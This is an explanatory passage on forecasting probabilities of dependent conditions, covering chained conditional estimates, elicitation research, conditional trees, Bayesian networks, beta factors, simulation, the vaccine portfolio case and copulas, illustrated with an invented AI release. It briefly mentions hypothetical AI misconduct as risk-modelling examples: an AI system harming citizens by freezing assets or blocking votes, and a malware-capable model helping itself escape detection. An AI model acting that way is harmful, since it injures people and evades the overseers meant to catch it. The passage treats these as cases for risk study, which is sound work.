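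A derailment such as a war or a depression delays a technology but rarely makes it impossible, so the relevant probability is that the delay lasts past 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders define the steps this way. They put the chance of a depression in 20 years at about 10%, then halve it because they expect only half of depressions to cause a long enough delay. How much a delay matters depends on how early the other steps succeed. If AGI turns out to be easier than they thought, it may arrive years before 2043, and a war in the 2030s would matter less. But almost any interruption would push AGI past 2043 if it were otherwise going to arrive just before then.

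The difficulty of the problem therefore affects the outcomes of all ten steps, and so does how much AI speeds up AI research. People who expect AI to do much of that research should expect the technical steps to succeed or fail together, while those who expect little help from it will find the ten figures more reasonable.

A reader can test the conditioning with the last column of the table. If AIs exist that learn any job faster than a person does and cost less than $25 an hour to run, the figures give only a 10% chance that AI will be doing nearly all valuable work by the deadline. Someone who would say 50% thinks the combined probability of the later steps is too low by a factor of five, whatever they think about the first three. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could answer that robots, factories and politics would still take years.

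Nobody can score the forecast before 2043 unless the outcome happens sooner. AI has also changed a lot since 2023, so the ten figures are more useful as an example of method than as a current estimate.

### How well people answer such questions

Experiments suggest that judging the whole outcome directly has its own bias, though a forecaster might prefer it if multiplying stages is risky. *Paradoxes and Probabilities* (Irvine, 2024) studied how ordinary people decide civil lawsuits in which the plaintiff must prove several elements, each to the standard of "more likely than not". If two elements are independent and each has a 60% chance of being true, the chance that both are true is 36%.

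Across four studies, fewer than 10% of participants followed the multiplication rule, and most averaged the strength of the elements. In one study, people read detailed cases with either two or four elements and gave equivalent answers for both. In another, Irvine supplied the probabilities as numbers, and a short tutorial on probability made multiplication more common. The legal setting may explain some of these results, since participants had to say who should win, and a person can reasonably think that a plaintiff who has proved every element deserves to. But Irvine also cites work by Bar-Hillel from 1973 that didn't involve a courtroom, in which people overestimated their chances in gambles that required several successful draws from an urn.

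Someone who averages the five conditions of the invented release would put its chance at 85%, and would still say 85% after adding a sixth condition of the same kind. After the scandal, the same person would still think the release likely, putting its chance at 62% instead of 27%. Asking people only for the conditional probabilities and multiplying them on paper is therefore safer.

It is less clear whether people can supply good conditional probabilities. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared six ways of asking about the link between two quantities. According to Werner and colleagues, the participants were business students with some training in statistics, who judged pairs such as height and weight or share prices and stock indices. The researchers checked the answers against real data.

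Asking participants directly for the correlation was the most accurate method. It tended not to produce mathematically inconsistent answers, and participants found it less difficult than the others. A seven-point verbal scale, from a very strong negative relationship to a very strong positive one, also did well. Asking for a conditional probability (how likely one quantity is to be above its median if the other is above its own) came fourth of six for accuracy and was among the worst for consistency. Asking for a joint probability was the least accurate method and often produced answers that were impossible for the pair.

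This comparison is weaker evidence against the chain rule than it looks, because it differs from a deployment forecast in two ways. Students have seen thousands of people of various heights and weights, but nobody has seen thousands of AI releases, so a forecaster has little experience on which to base a correlation. The test also converted every answer into a correlation, which magnifies small errors in probability. If both quantities follow a bell curve, an answer of 60% to the median question corresponds to a correlation of 0.31 and an answer of 70% to 0.59, so a ten-point error nearly doubles the correlation. In a chain of conditions, giving 80% instead of 90% for one condition lowers the product by only a ninth. A forecaster who gives correlations would also need a model to turn them into a joint probability.

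Later work is inconclusive. A review by Werner and colleagues describes a 2013 experiment in which 14 experts judged how sulphur dioxide emissions in Alabama related to fine particles in the air. Half of the comparison favoured asking for correlations and half favoured asking for conditional probabilities, depending on how the researchers measured accuracy. The researchers could not draw a firm conclusion, partly because the two groups had worked with different versions of the model. The review also found that experts became more uneasy as the list of assumptions in a question grew. This unease is a problem for long chains of conditions, and a reason to prefer five well-chosen conditions to ten.

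Several aids do seem to help. Moskowitz and Sarin, whose 1983 study Werner and colleagues describe, gave people a table of joint probabilities to fill in, and performance improved greatly. For the first two conditions of the invented release, the table would look like this:

| | Passes its tests | Would fail its tests |
|---|---|---|
| Developer finishes the model | 76% | 9% |
| Developer does not finish | 9% | 6% |

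The four cells must add up to 100%, and each row and column must add up to a marginal probability, so inconsistent answers are easy to see. The dependence is easiest to see in the bottom right cell, where both conditions fail. If the conditions were independent, this would happen only 2% of the time. Many people will find it easier to say whether a double failure has a 2% or a 6% chance than to choose between 85% and 90% for a success.

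Rewording the question as a frequency may also help, for example, "Of 100 such developers that finished their models, how many would pass the tests?" The evidence for this comes from judgements about single quantities. Clemen and colleagues found that training in a method improved answers somewhat, and that averaging one person's answers from several methods could also improve them. Winkler and Clemen (2004) extended this to groups in *Multiple Methods* and found that adding experts and adding methods both improved accuracy, though each addition helped less than the one before.

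### Conditional trees

Conditional questions can also show which events are worth watching. In *Conditional Trees*, written for the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find these events. A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network (a diagram of which events depend on which). It starts from one final question and branches on earlier events that would change the answer.

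The researchers' final question was whether AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and asked each for events that would significantly shift their estimate. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening, in some cases assuming that an earlier event in the tree had happened. The interviews produced 75 questions with clear rules for settling them. Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of each event and said how their answer to the final question would change if it happened and if it did not.

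The researchers ranked the events by value of information, which depends on how much a forecaster expects to revise the final answer once the event is settled. An event that would change everything but almost certainly won't happen scores low. So does a likely event that would change little. A simple version of the measure is the average size of the revision, weighted by the chances of the two outcomes. For the invented release it gives:

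| Possible branch | Probability | Total if yes | Total if no | Average revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model passes its safety tests | 85% | 73% | 0% | 19 points |
| An AI failure becomes a national scandal | 12% | 27% | 67% | 8 points |
| The government bans all new models | 1% | 0% | 63% | 1 point |

The ban would do the most damage of the three if it happened, but a forecaster with time to research only one branch should choose the safety tests.

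McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the ten AI questions that had the most users on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average. For questions settled between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but that difference was not statistically significant. Their most informative question, about large-scale deaths caused by AI and an ineffective response to them, scored 6.3% of the maximum value, while the best platform question scored 0.3%.

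The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because popular questions are often interesting in themselves and nobody chose them as indicators of extinction. The scores also reflect how eight people expected to change their minds, which may differ from how they will. The Trump case suggests that imagined events may change people's minds less than real ones. The first real test will come when the questions for 2030 are settled. The method is also expensive, so the researchers suggest writing only one or two questions per interview, or using language models for some of the work.

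Conditional questions can be hard to interpret. For example, the experts thought extinction more likely if an AI system first did serious harm to a country's citizens through administrative means, such as freezing their assets or keeping them from voting. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, a reader asked why. Such an event would suggest that AI is dangerous, but it might also frighten governments into acting, which could lower the probability of extinction overall.

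The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that those experts may have expected this kind of harm to provoke little reaction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* had reported the opposite result. In that study of 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger, the more worried participants said that warning events involving many deaths or great damage would lower their estimate of the risk.

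A conditional probability has to include both what an event reveals and what it causes. This is why the chance of release given a scandal was 27% or 21%, depending on whether the scandal could also change the climate. Forecasters who give different answers may agree about what the event reveals but disagree about what it causes, so it helps to ask about each separately.

### Paired questions on forecasting platforms

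Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) put the four most informative nearer-term questions to the public as conditional pairs. For each pair, forecasters estimate the probability of the final outcome twice, once assuming that an event happens and once assuming that it does not. When it is known whether the event happened, the platform cancels the question whose assumption was false and scores the other.

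Asking for both conditional probabilities allows a consistency check that a single forecast does not. If users give the scandal a 12% chance, and the release a 27% chance with the scandal and a 67% chance without it, they imply a 62% chance of release overall. A separate question that puts the same release at 44% is inconsistent with these forecasts. The forecast that assumes a scandal is the weaker of the two, because the platform will cancel that question if no scandal happens. With an 88% chance of cancellation, users have little reason to work hard on it, although everyone will want the answer if the scandal happens.

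The same questions can show where people disagree. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* describes asking several people for the probability of one outcome given each of many events, then comparing which events matter most to each person. It also suggests borrowing another person's list of steps and filling in one's own probabilities, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite their readers to do. This works only if both sides understand the steps in the same way. A critic who doesn't know what "inventing the algorithms" covers can't usefully replace the 60% with another number.

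### Common errors

Most mistakes in a chain of conditional probabilities leave a trace in the forecaster's own figures.

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Using marginal probabilities | The later answers are no higher than the forecaster would give with no assumptions at all |
| Updating too little on imagined success | When early conditions really do hold, the forecaster wants to raise the later answers |
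| Including a step that is not required | Someone can describe a successful release in which that step failed |
| Counting one obstacle twice | Two steps fail for the same reason, yet the later one is no more likely once the earlier one has held |
| Avoiding high probabilities | Splitting a step in two lowers the total |
| Confusing the inverse | Answering in the opposite order gives a different product |
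| Averaging instead of multiplying | The total is higher than the probability of the least likely condition |

However, conditional probabilities should not always rise as earlier conditions are met. When two conditions trade off against each other, as extra safety work and finishing on time do, meeting one should lower the probability of the other. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were right to let some of their later steps become less likely, whether or not their particular figures are correct.

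The chain is also laborious to update when news arrives. After the scandal, the correct answers change from 85%, 90%, 92%, 94% and 94% to 62%, 71%, 80%, 86% and 90%. The first answer falls by 23 points and the last by only 4, because four successes after a scandal would be strong evidence that the climate was permissive after all. A forecaster who lowers only the first answer gets an overall probability of 45% instead of 27%. Few people would find the right pattern by intuition, and the five answers don't help, because they don't identify the cause that the conditions share.

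## Modelling common causes by name

A forecaster can instead include the shared cause in the model. When news about the cause arrives, the forecaster updates one number, and the probability of every condition that depends on the cause changes with it.

The standard tool is the Bayesian network, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl formalised in the 1980s. It is a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain and an arrow runs from each cause to whatever depends on it directly. Each node has a table of probabilities, with one entry for each combination of states its direct causes can take. If two conditions share a cause but have no arrow between them, the forecaster is assuming they are independent once the state of that cause is known. The two-climate example is a Bayesian network with one cause and five arrows.

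### Building the network

A forecaster can find common causes by taking the conditions two at a time and asking what would make both fail. Nuclear engineers do something similar when they look for features that components share, such as design, installation, maintenance or room. AI developers may share a regulator, a supplier, an investor or a technical method. A cause belongs in the model only if its state is uncertain and it affects at least two conditions, because an influence on only one condition is already included in that condition's probability.

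Suppose the developer in the invented release buys its chips from a single supplier and needs them to train the model and to serve it to users. The supplier is then a second common cause, alongside the political climate.

Each cause needs a few states, worded so that people can later agree which one occurred. Here supply is *normal* if the supplier delivers at least three-quarters of the chips it promised for the year, and *short* if it delivers fewer. The forecaster gives short supply a 20% chance, the same as a restrictive climate, and assumes that neither cause affects the other. If an alarmed government might restrict chip exports, the forecaster should draw an arrow from the climate to the supplier and make short supply more likely in a restrictive climate.

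In the network, computing capacity no longer depends on the climate, only on the supplier. The safety tests, the government and the managers' schedule depend only on the climate. Finishing the model depends on both, since a shortage slows training and public hostility can cost the developer staff and money. The forecaster then fills in the probabilities:

| | Permissive, normal supply | Permissive, short supply | Restrictive, normal supply | Restrictive, short supply |
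|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of this combination | 64% | 16% | 16% | 4% |
| Model finished | 95% | 75% | 70% | 25% |
| Enough computing capacity | 95% | 45% | 95% | 45% |
| Each of the other three conditions | 95% | 95% | 45% | 45% |
| All five hold | 77% | 29% | 6% | 1% |

Every condition still has a marginal probability of 85%. Weighting the last row by the first gives a total of 55%.

With two separate causes, the total is 55%, compared with 62% with one cause and 44% under independence. It is 7 points lower than with one cause, even though no condition has become less likely, because bad political years and bad years for chips usually don't coincide. Two separate causes therefore disrupt more years in total than a single cause that affects all the conditions at once. A forecaster who combines every influence into one "climate" will overstate the dependence between the conditions and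 the chance that they all hold.

### How evidence spreads through the network

A forecaster enters a piece of news by fixing the state of one node, or changing its odds, and then recalculating the others. The next table shows the results for several kinds of news. The rival in the last three rows works in the same climate, uses the same supplier and has the same chances of finishing its model.

| What the forecaster learns | Restrictive climate | Short supply | Model finished | Tests passed | Enough capacity | Total |
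|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 20% | 85% | 85% | 85% | 55% |
| An AI failure becomes a national scandal | 67% | 20% | 71% | 62% | 85% | 26% |
| Supply is short | 20% | 100% | 65% | 85% | 45% | 23% |
| A rival fails to finish its model | 52% | 47% | 68% | 69% | 72% | 26% |
| The rival fails and supply is short | 43% | 100% | 54% | 74% | 45% | 17% |
| The rival fails but supply is normal | 60% | 0% | 80% | 65% | 95% | 35% |

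The scandal, with its likelihood ratio of 8, lowers the probability of every condition except computing capacity. The shortage lowers the probability of only the two conditions that need chips. The two events have nearly the same effect on the overall probability, but a forecaster would watch Congress after the scandal and chip deliveries after the shortage.

In this model, the rival's failure is evidence about both causes, the climate and the supplier, but does not itself cause anything. The forecaster uses the failure to update the probabilities of the two causes, then uses those to update the probabilities of the developer's own conditions. The overall probability falls by more than half even though nothing has happened to the developer.

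If the forecaster then learns that supply is short, the shortage partly explains the rival's trouble. The chance of a restrictive climate falls from 52% to 43%, and the developer's model becomes more likely to pass its tests. The overall probability still drops to 17%, because the developer needs the same chips. If supply turns out to be normal, the chance of a restrictive climate rises to 60%, yet the overall probability rises to 35%. Statisticians call this "explaining away". The climate and the supplier were independent before the rival failed, but afterwards news about one changes the probability of the other.

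### The beta factor

Engineers often know that backup systems tend to fail together but cannot list every reason. In 1975 the engineer Karl Fleming proposed a model for nuclear safety that accounts for these joint failures with one extra number, the beta factor (β). It is the share of a component's failures that simultaneously disable all of its backups.

Suppose a plant has two backup systems, and each has a 1% chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, both systems fail 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of failures are shared, the calculation has two parts:

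- Shared failures: 0.1 × 1% = 0.1%.
- Separate failures that happen to coincide: (0.9 × 1%)² = 0.008%.

The chance that both fail is therefore about 0.11%, or 11 times what it would be if failures were independent. Nearly all of it comes from shared failures, so a third backup of the same kind would hardly help. Ten systems would all fail together once in 10²⁰ occasions if their failures were independent, but about once in 10,000 if only one failure in a hundred were shared.

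To estimate β, analysts divide the number of shared failures in the failure records by the number of all failures. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* gives the example of two computer disks that hold the same data. If overheating that destroyed both disks accounts for 8 of every 100 disk failures, β is 0.08. Shared failures are rare at any single nuclear plant, so analysts pool records from many plants and apply the pooled share to the failure rate of the plant they are studying. The pooled share may be wrong for an unusual plant, such as one whose two pumps come from different manufacturers. Watson and Edwards (1979) studied shared failures in nuclear safety and aircraft systems and found that the main causes were errors in maintenance and errors in design, which a second pump of the same design would also have.

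The model also treats shared failures as all-or-nothing, so a common cause can't disable three systems out of four. Later nuclear models, such as the alpha-factor model, add a separate parameter for each number of components that fail together.

The same shortcut works for the forecast with three developers and a single shared climate. Each developer had a 38% chance of failing to release, and all three failed 20% of the time. If half of each developer's failures are shared (β = 0.5), the beta-factor calculation gives 0.19 + 0.19³, which is also about 20%. So a forecaster can get close to the right answer without describing a climate, if they can judge that roughly half of what might stop one developer would stop them all. But β doesn't identify the shared causes, so it can't be used to work out how far a scandal should move the forecast. Also, nobody has records of a hundred failed AI releases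 from which to estimate β.

### Drawing each risk once

Project planners usually handle common causes by simulation. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer plays out a project thousands of times with random costs and durations, and the planner counts how often it finishes on time. If the computer draws each task's values independently, overruns in some tasks tend to cancel out savings in others, and the range of outcomes is too narrow. According to Project NPV's *Correlating Risk Model Inputs*, independence is usually unrealistic because, at a minimum, management quality is liable to affect all of a project's activities.

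David Hulett, a project risk consultant, developed the risk-driver method to model risks that affect several tasks at once. The planner lists named risks, such as a shortage of welders, and gives each one a probability, a range of effects and a list of the tasks it affects. In each run of the simulation, the computer randomly sets, once, whether each risk occurs and how severe it is, then applies that result to every task on the risk's list.

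For example, suppose a project has two ten-week tasks, one after the other, and a 50% chance of a welder shortage that makes both tasks 20% longer. If the computer draws the shortage once per run, the project takes either 20 or 24 weeks and has a 50% chance of finishing within 22. If the computer draws the shortage separately for each task, half the runs take exactly 22 weeks and the chance rises to 75%.

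A simulation of the AI release should follow the same rule. In each run, the computer draws the climate and the supplier once, then draws the five conditions given those states. Ten thousand runs would give a total probability of about 55%, usually to within a point. Drawing a new climate and supplier for every condition, an easy mistake to make in a spreadsheet, would make the conditions independent again and give 44%.

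NASA uses simulations to estimate the probability that a larger project will both stay within its budget and finish by its planned date. It calculates this joint cost and schedule confidence level as the share of runs in which both happen, and has generally aimed for 70%. Suppose a mission has a 75% chance of keeping to its budget and a 75% chance of meeting its date. If these were independent, the joint level would be 56%. The true figure is higher because late projects tend to be expensive, since NASA must pay their staff for longer, but it can't exceed 75%. Checking the budget and the date separately therefore won't show whether the mission meets the 70% target.

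### The COVID-19 vaccine portfolio

The economists Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021) built a forecast with named common causes for a real deployment in 2020. In *Preparing for a Pandemic*, they asked how many candidate vaccines a government should support before anyone knew which would work. Early support meant paying for factories during the clinical trials and losing the money if the candidate failed. To succeed, a candidate had to pass its trials, win approval and reach large-scale production quickly.

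Their model, which they describe in Ahuja, Athey and colleagues' *Online Appendix Preparing for a Pandemic* (2021), has four levels at which a problem can occur. A platform is a broad technology, such as RNA or inactivated virus, and a subcategory is a particular version of it. These were the probabilities in August 2020:

| Level | Which candidates share a problem | Chance that there is no problem |
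|---|---|---|
| Overall | All of them | 90% |
| Platform | Those using the same technology | 80% for four established platforms, 60% for RNA, 40% for DNA |
| Subcategory | Those using the same version of it | 80% |
| Candidate | None | 50% in phase 3 trials, 32% in phase 2, 23% in phase 1, 14% before human trials |

A candidate succeeds only if all four levels are free of problems. For a candidate in phase 3 (the final stage of trials) on an established platform, the chance of success is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 29%. For an RNA vaccine at the same stage, it is 22%.

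The economists did not have to estimate any correlations, because the shared levels produce them. The following figures, calculated from the economists' probabilities, show how the result for one phase 3 candidate changes another's 29% chance of success when both are on established platforms.

| How the two candidates are related | If the first succeeds | If the first fails |
|---|---|---|
| Same subcategory | 50% | 20% |
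| Same platform, different subcategory | 40% | 24% |
| Different platforms | 32% | 28% |

Diversifying across platforms therefore raises the chance of success more than adding similar candidates does. Four phase 3 candidates in one subcategory have a 54% chance of producing at least one vaccine, while four on different established platforms have a 71% chance, close to the 74% they would have if they were independent. A government can't raise the chance above 58% by adding more candidates to a single subcategory, because 58% is the probability that none of the three shared levels has a problem.

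With these figures, Ahuja and colleagues calculated that the best portfolio for the United States contained 27 candidates, with expected benefits of $923 per person and costs of $170. Half the budget would have paid for 18 candidates and still produced 84% of the benefits. The best number for Chile, a poorer country, was 12. These portfolios are large partly because each month of the pandemic was expensive. With the same dependence but less at stake, the best portfolio would contain fewer candidates.

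Governments invested less than the model suggested. In Marginal Revolution's *AcceleratingHT* (2020), the economist Alex Tabarrok, one of the group, had proposed building capacity for 15 to 20 candidates. By June 2020 the American programme, Operation Warp Speed, had chosen five companies as finalists. Tabarrok objected in Marginal Revolution's *Operation Warp Speed Needs to Go to Warp 10* (2020) that the programme was narrowing its list too early and should also support some candidates that were less likely to succeed.

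The group also tested stronger dependence by doubling the chance of a problem at the subcategory level and halving it at the candidate level, intending to keep each candidate's overall chance of success the same. The best American portfolio grew from 27 candidates to 30, which they attributed to a need to diversify. But on the August figures, the overall chances change. For a phase 3 candidate, the combined chance of passing these two levels rises from 40% (0.8 × 0.5) to 45% (0.6 × 0.75), and for one that has not reached human trials it triples, from 11% to 34%. The three extra candidates may therefore reflect better odds as much as stronger dependence. A fair test of dependence would have to keep each candidate's overall chance of success fixed.

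Several vaccines succeeded, including those on the untried RNA platform, and by January 2021 only one candidate that had received substantial investment had definitely failed. Ahuja and colleagues accept that they may have underestimated the chances of success or the correlation, or that the world may have been lucky, and one pandemic isn't enough to tell which. The successes are weaker evidence against the model than they seem, because candidates that share causes tend to succeed together. In the model, every phase 3 candidate had a 50% chance of success once the shared levels turned out to be free of problems.

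### What the method costs

Researchers who model AI risks have recently begun to recommend this approach. Touzet and colleagues advise combining tools such as fault trees with methods that allow for dependence, such as Bayesian networks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current models assume independence and describes this assumption as rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection, so the same ability makes several steps of a cyberattack easier.

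Modellers avoid estimating correlations directly because the number of pairs grows quickly. Five parameters have ten pairwise correlations, and ten parameters have 45. A Bayesian network needs numbers only where there are arrows, but its probability tables also grow quickly as causes are added. The network for the release has 14 independent probabilities. A single condition that depended on five causes would need 32 if each cause had two states and 243 if each had three.

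One way to keep the tables small is to assume, as the vaccine model does, that each cause reduces the chance of success by its own fixed proportion. Each extra cause then adds one number instead of doubling the table. The assumption fails when two causes together reduce the chance by more than their separate reductions imply. In the release example, it would give a 55% chance of finishing the model, instead of 25%, when the climate is restrictive and supply is short.

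That error would hardly matter, however. Both causes go wrong together only 4% of the time, and release is then very unlikely anyway, so replacing 25% with 55% raises the overall probability by less than 0.1 percentage points. Raising the chance of a restrictive climate from 20% to 30% lowers the overall probability from 55% to 49%. A forecaster can change the numbers one at a time to find which ones affect the result most, and then spend most of the effort on estimating those.

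Jackson and colleagues warn that extra detail can create a false sense of accuracy, and that the parameters describing dependence may be too uncertain to be worth including. This is a good reason to model two causes instead of ten, but not to model none, because leaving dependence out is the same as estimating it at exactly zero.

The diagram's causal structure is also an assumption, and Touzet and colleagues note that it can be difficult to validate fully. A standard Bayesian network also can't contain loops, though real causes often form them. For example, an alarmed public may lead developers to delay their releases, and the delays may then calm the public. The forecaster can represent this by splitting the climate into two nodes, one for spring and one for autumn, but must then estimate more probabilities. Alternatively, the forecaster can keep the model simple and rebuild it when something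 important changes. The workshop participants generally agreed that new evidence should trigger updates, rather than a fixed schedule.

Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different structures. If the results agree, the forecaster can be more confident in them, and if they disagree, the difference shows which assumptions matter. The two versions of the release example give 62% and 55% before the scandal but 27% and 26% after it, so the choice between them matters much less by then. Agreement is less reassuring when the same people built all the models, since they may have left the same cause out of each one.

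The most serious weakness of naming causes is that some may be overlooked. Jackson and colleagues point out that an AI risk model covering only some possible scenarios may give only a lower bound on the risk. A deployment forecast will be too high if it leaves out an obstacle and too low if it leaves out an alternative route. If it includes the conditions but omits a link between them, the effect is the same as wrongly assuming independence.

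A partial solution is to include a cause called "anything else" that affects every condition. The top level of the vaccine model does much the same, allowing a 10% chance that some unspecified feature of the virus would make every candidate fail. The size of such a cause is hard to judge, but past cases can help if there are enough of them. If failures still cluster after the forecaster has allowed for all the named causes, that suggests a cause is missing, as Das and colleagues found with company defaults.

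## Modelling dependence with a correlation, and bounding it when it is unknown

A forecaster may be confident that the conditions tend to hold or fail together but not know why. The forecaster can then use a single unobserved number, called the latent factor, to represent everything the conditions share, and choose only how strongly each condition depends on it. Lenders often use this method to model company defaults.

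### The one-factor model

In the one-factor Gaussian model, each condition has a score made of a shared part and a part of its own. The condition holds if its score is high enough. For condition *i*, the score is:

Sᵢ = √ρ · M + √(1 − ρ) · Zᵢ

- Sᵢ is the score of condition *i*.
- M is the latent factor, which is the same for every condition.
- Zᵢ is the condition's own luck, independent of M and of the luck of the other conditions.
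- ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two scores, from 0 to 1.

M and every Zᵢ follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Because of the square roots, each score follows the same curve whatever the value of ρ.

The forecaster then sets a threshold for each condition so that the chance of its score exceeding the threshold equals the condition's marginal probability. For example, about 85% of a standard bell curve lies above −1.04, so a condition with an 85% probability holds if its score is above −1.04.

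If the latent factor were known, the only remaining uncertainty would be each condition's own luck. The conditions would then be independent, and the forecaster could multiply their probabilities:

P(all *n* hold, given M = m) = Φ((t₁ + √ρ · m) ÷ √(1 − ρ)) × … × Φ((tₙ + √ρ · m) ÷ √(1 − ρ))

- P means "the probability that", and *n* is the number of conditions.
- m is a particular value of the latent factor.
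- Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.
- tᵢ is the threshold for condition *i* with its sign reversed, so it is 1.04 for an 85% condition.

To get the total, the forecaster averages this product over all values of m, weighted by the bell curve. The lecture slides *Models for Default Correlation* use the same two steps to find how many loans in a portfolio will default.

For the invented release, suppose the score correlation is 0.5. Each factor in the product is then Φ(1.47 + m).

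| Latent factor, in standard deviations | One condition holds | All five hold |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 99% | 97% |
| 0 | 93% | 69% |
| −1 | 68% | 14% |
| −2 | 30% | 0.2% |
| Average over all values | 85% | 60% |

The 60% is close to the 62% from the two-climate model, although this model uses a continuous scale from very bad to very good years instead of two climates.

The total changes most in the middle of that scale, so the same piece of news can matter a lot in an average year and hardly at all in a very good or very bad one. If the latent factor drops from 0 to −1, the total falls by 55 points. A rise from +1 to +2 adds only about 3 points, because the release was already almost certain, and a drop from −2 to −3 removes almost nothing. The total changes fastest at about −0.4, where a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation moves it by 6 points and each condition's probability by about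 2.

Nobody observes the latent factor directly, so the forecast averages over its possible values, and news about the factor changes the weights in that average. Suppose a rival developer depends on the same factor and fails to meet one comparable condition. The factor's expected value then falls from 0 to about −1.1, and the original developer's overall probability falls from 60% to 22%. The two-climate model also gives 22%.

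When the correlation between scores is 0.5, the correlation between the yes-or-no outcomes is only about 0.28. A forecaster who estimates the correlation between outcomes from past cases and enters it as ρ, the correlation between scores, will therefore understate the dependence.

The conditions need not all depend equally on the factor. The forecaster can vary how much of each score is shared, and set the shared part to zero for a condition unrelated to the others. If computing capacity is independent and the other four conditions keep their correlation of 0.5, the total is 55%.

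### Choosing the correlation

The total for the release depends on ρ as follows:

| Score correlation | Total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44% |
| 0.25 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.75 | 69% |
| 1 | 85% |

People can estimate correlations only roughly. Clemen and Reilly (1999), in *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis*, asked 58 business students about three pairs of financial returns, such as those of two American stock indices. The students gave a correlation directly and answered two indirect questions that the researchers converted into correlations. The average error was about 0.25 with all three methods, and the students tended to underestimate the two strongest correlations. Later experiments by Clemen and colleagues supported asking for the correlation directly.

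An error of 0.25 in the correlation, in either direction, would move the release total by 8 or 9 points. That is substantial, but assuming independence when the right correlation is 0.5 gives an error of 16 points, so a rough estimate of the correlation is better than assuming independence.

Clemen and Reilly also tested the effect of errors of this size in a model of an invented airline deciding whether to buy a used aircraft. They raised and lowered the correlations between inputs such as ticket prices and hours flown by 0.25, in every combination. In half the cases, expected profit stayed within 7% of its original value and the standard deviation of profit within 13%. They concluded that experts can judge correlations well enough to be useful, but noted that the accuracy needed depends on the decision.

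Five of their 81 combinations were mathematically impossible. For example, if A moves closely with B and B moves closely with C, then A and C can't move in opposite directions. The one-factor model avoids this problem because any single correlation from 0 to 1 is possible for any number of conditions. But Li (2000) notes in *On Default Correlation* that a negative correlation shared by *n* scores must be above −1/(*n* − 1), which is −0.25 for five conditions.

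Someone who finds correlations hard to judge can start from a conditional probability. In the release example, a 90% chance that the model passes its tests if the developer finishes it implies a score correlation of about 0.6. An estimate of 88% would imply about 0.4, and 92% about 0.7. Because small changes in the estimate shift the correlation this much, it is safer to ask about several pairs of events and average the correlations they imply.

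### Copulas

The Gaussian model is one example of a copula, a function that combines marginal probabilities into a joint probability using an assumption about dependence. Copulas work with ranks. In the release, each condition's outcome could be ranked from 0 for the best possible year to 1 for the worst, with every rank equally likely. A condition with an 85% probability holds if its rank is 0.85 or lower. The copula C gives the probability that each rank is at or below its chosen value, so the probability that all five conditions hold is C(0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85).

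If the conditions are independent, C multiplies the five numbers and gives 44%. If they always hold or fail together, C takes the smallest number and gives 85%. The Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5 gives 60%.

By Sklar's 1959 theorem, any joint distribution can be written as a copula applied to its marginal distributions. The forecaster can therefore estimate the probability of each condition separately and then choose the dependence between them. The one-factor model also requires fewer estimates. For five yes-or-no conditions, it needs only five probabilities and one correlation, while a complete table of the 32 combinations needs 31 separate numbers.

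As Clemen and Reilly explain, the copula is unique only if the quantities vary continuously, as prices and temperatures do. A yes-or-no condition depends only on which side of a threshold its rank falls. Many different copulas give the same probabilities for those outcomes but differ otherwise, so even perfect records of past releases could not identify the right one.

Copulas that give the same probabilities for every pair of conditions can still give different totals. Li describes a mixture in which the outcomes move together perfectly with some probability and are independent otherwise. Extended to the five conditions, with the same correlation of 0.28 between outcomes, the mixture gives a total of 56%, compared with 60% for the Gaussian copula. *On Modeling Correlated Random Variables in Risk Assessment* (Haas, 1999) similarly found that the method a simulation uses to correlate its inputs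 can substantially change the results.

The choice of copula can matter more for the chance that everything fails. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) uses a one-factor Gaussian copula to simulate several AI models answering the same yes-or-no question. When the models make similar errors, they are all wrong together more often than they would be if their errors were independent. Five advisers that are each wrong 15% of the time are all wrong about once in 13,000 questions if they are independent, but about once in 75 if their underlying scores in the copula have a correlation of 0.5.

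### Tail dependence

Tail dependence is the tendency of extreme outcomes to occur together. Statisticians measure it by taking the chance that one quantity is in its worst 1%, say, given that another is in its own worst 1%, and finding the limit of that chance as the 1% shrinks toward zero. For the Gaussian copula, the limit is zero unless the correlation is perfect.

To simulate the Student t copula, a computer draws Gaussian scores and divides all of them by the same random positive number. This number is usually near 1, but occasionally it is very small, which moves every score in that run much further from zero. This happens more often when a setting called the degrees of freedom is lower. The next table compares the Gaussian and t copulas when the score correlation is 0.5 and the t copula has four degrees of freedom.

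| If the first score is in its | Chance that the second is too, if independent | Gaussian | Student t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 15% | 15% | 38% | 42% |
| Worst 1% | 1% | 13% | 29% |
| Worst 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 26% |

The two copulas give similar probabilities for ordinary failures, so the total for the release is 62% with the t copula and 60% with the Gaussian. For extreme events, they give very different probabilities. Suppose two forecasters choose the same correlation but different copulas, and chip deliveries fall to a level expected once in a century. The forecaster using the Gaussian copula would give a 13% chance that investment in AI had also fallen to its once-in-a-century level, while the one using the t copula would give 29%, even though they might have agreed about every forecast in normal years.

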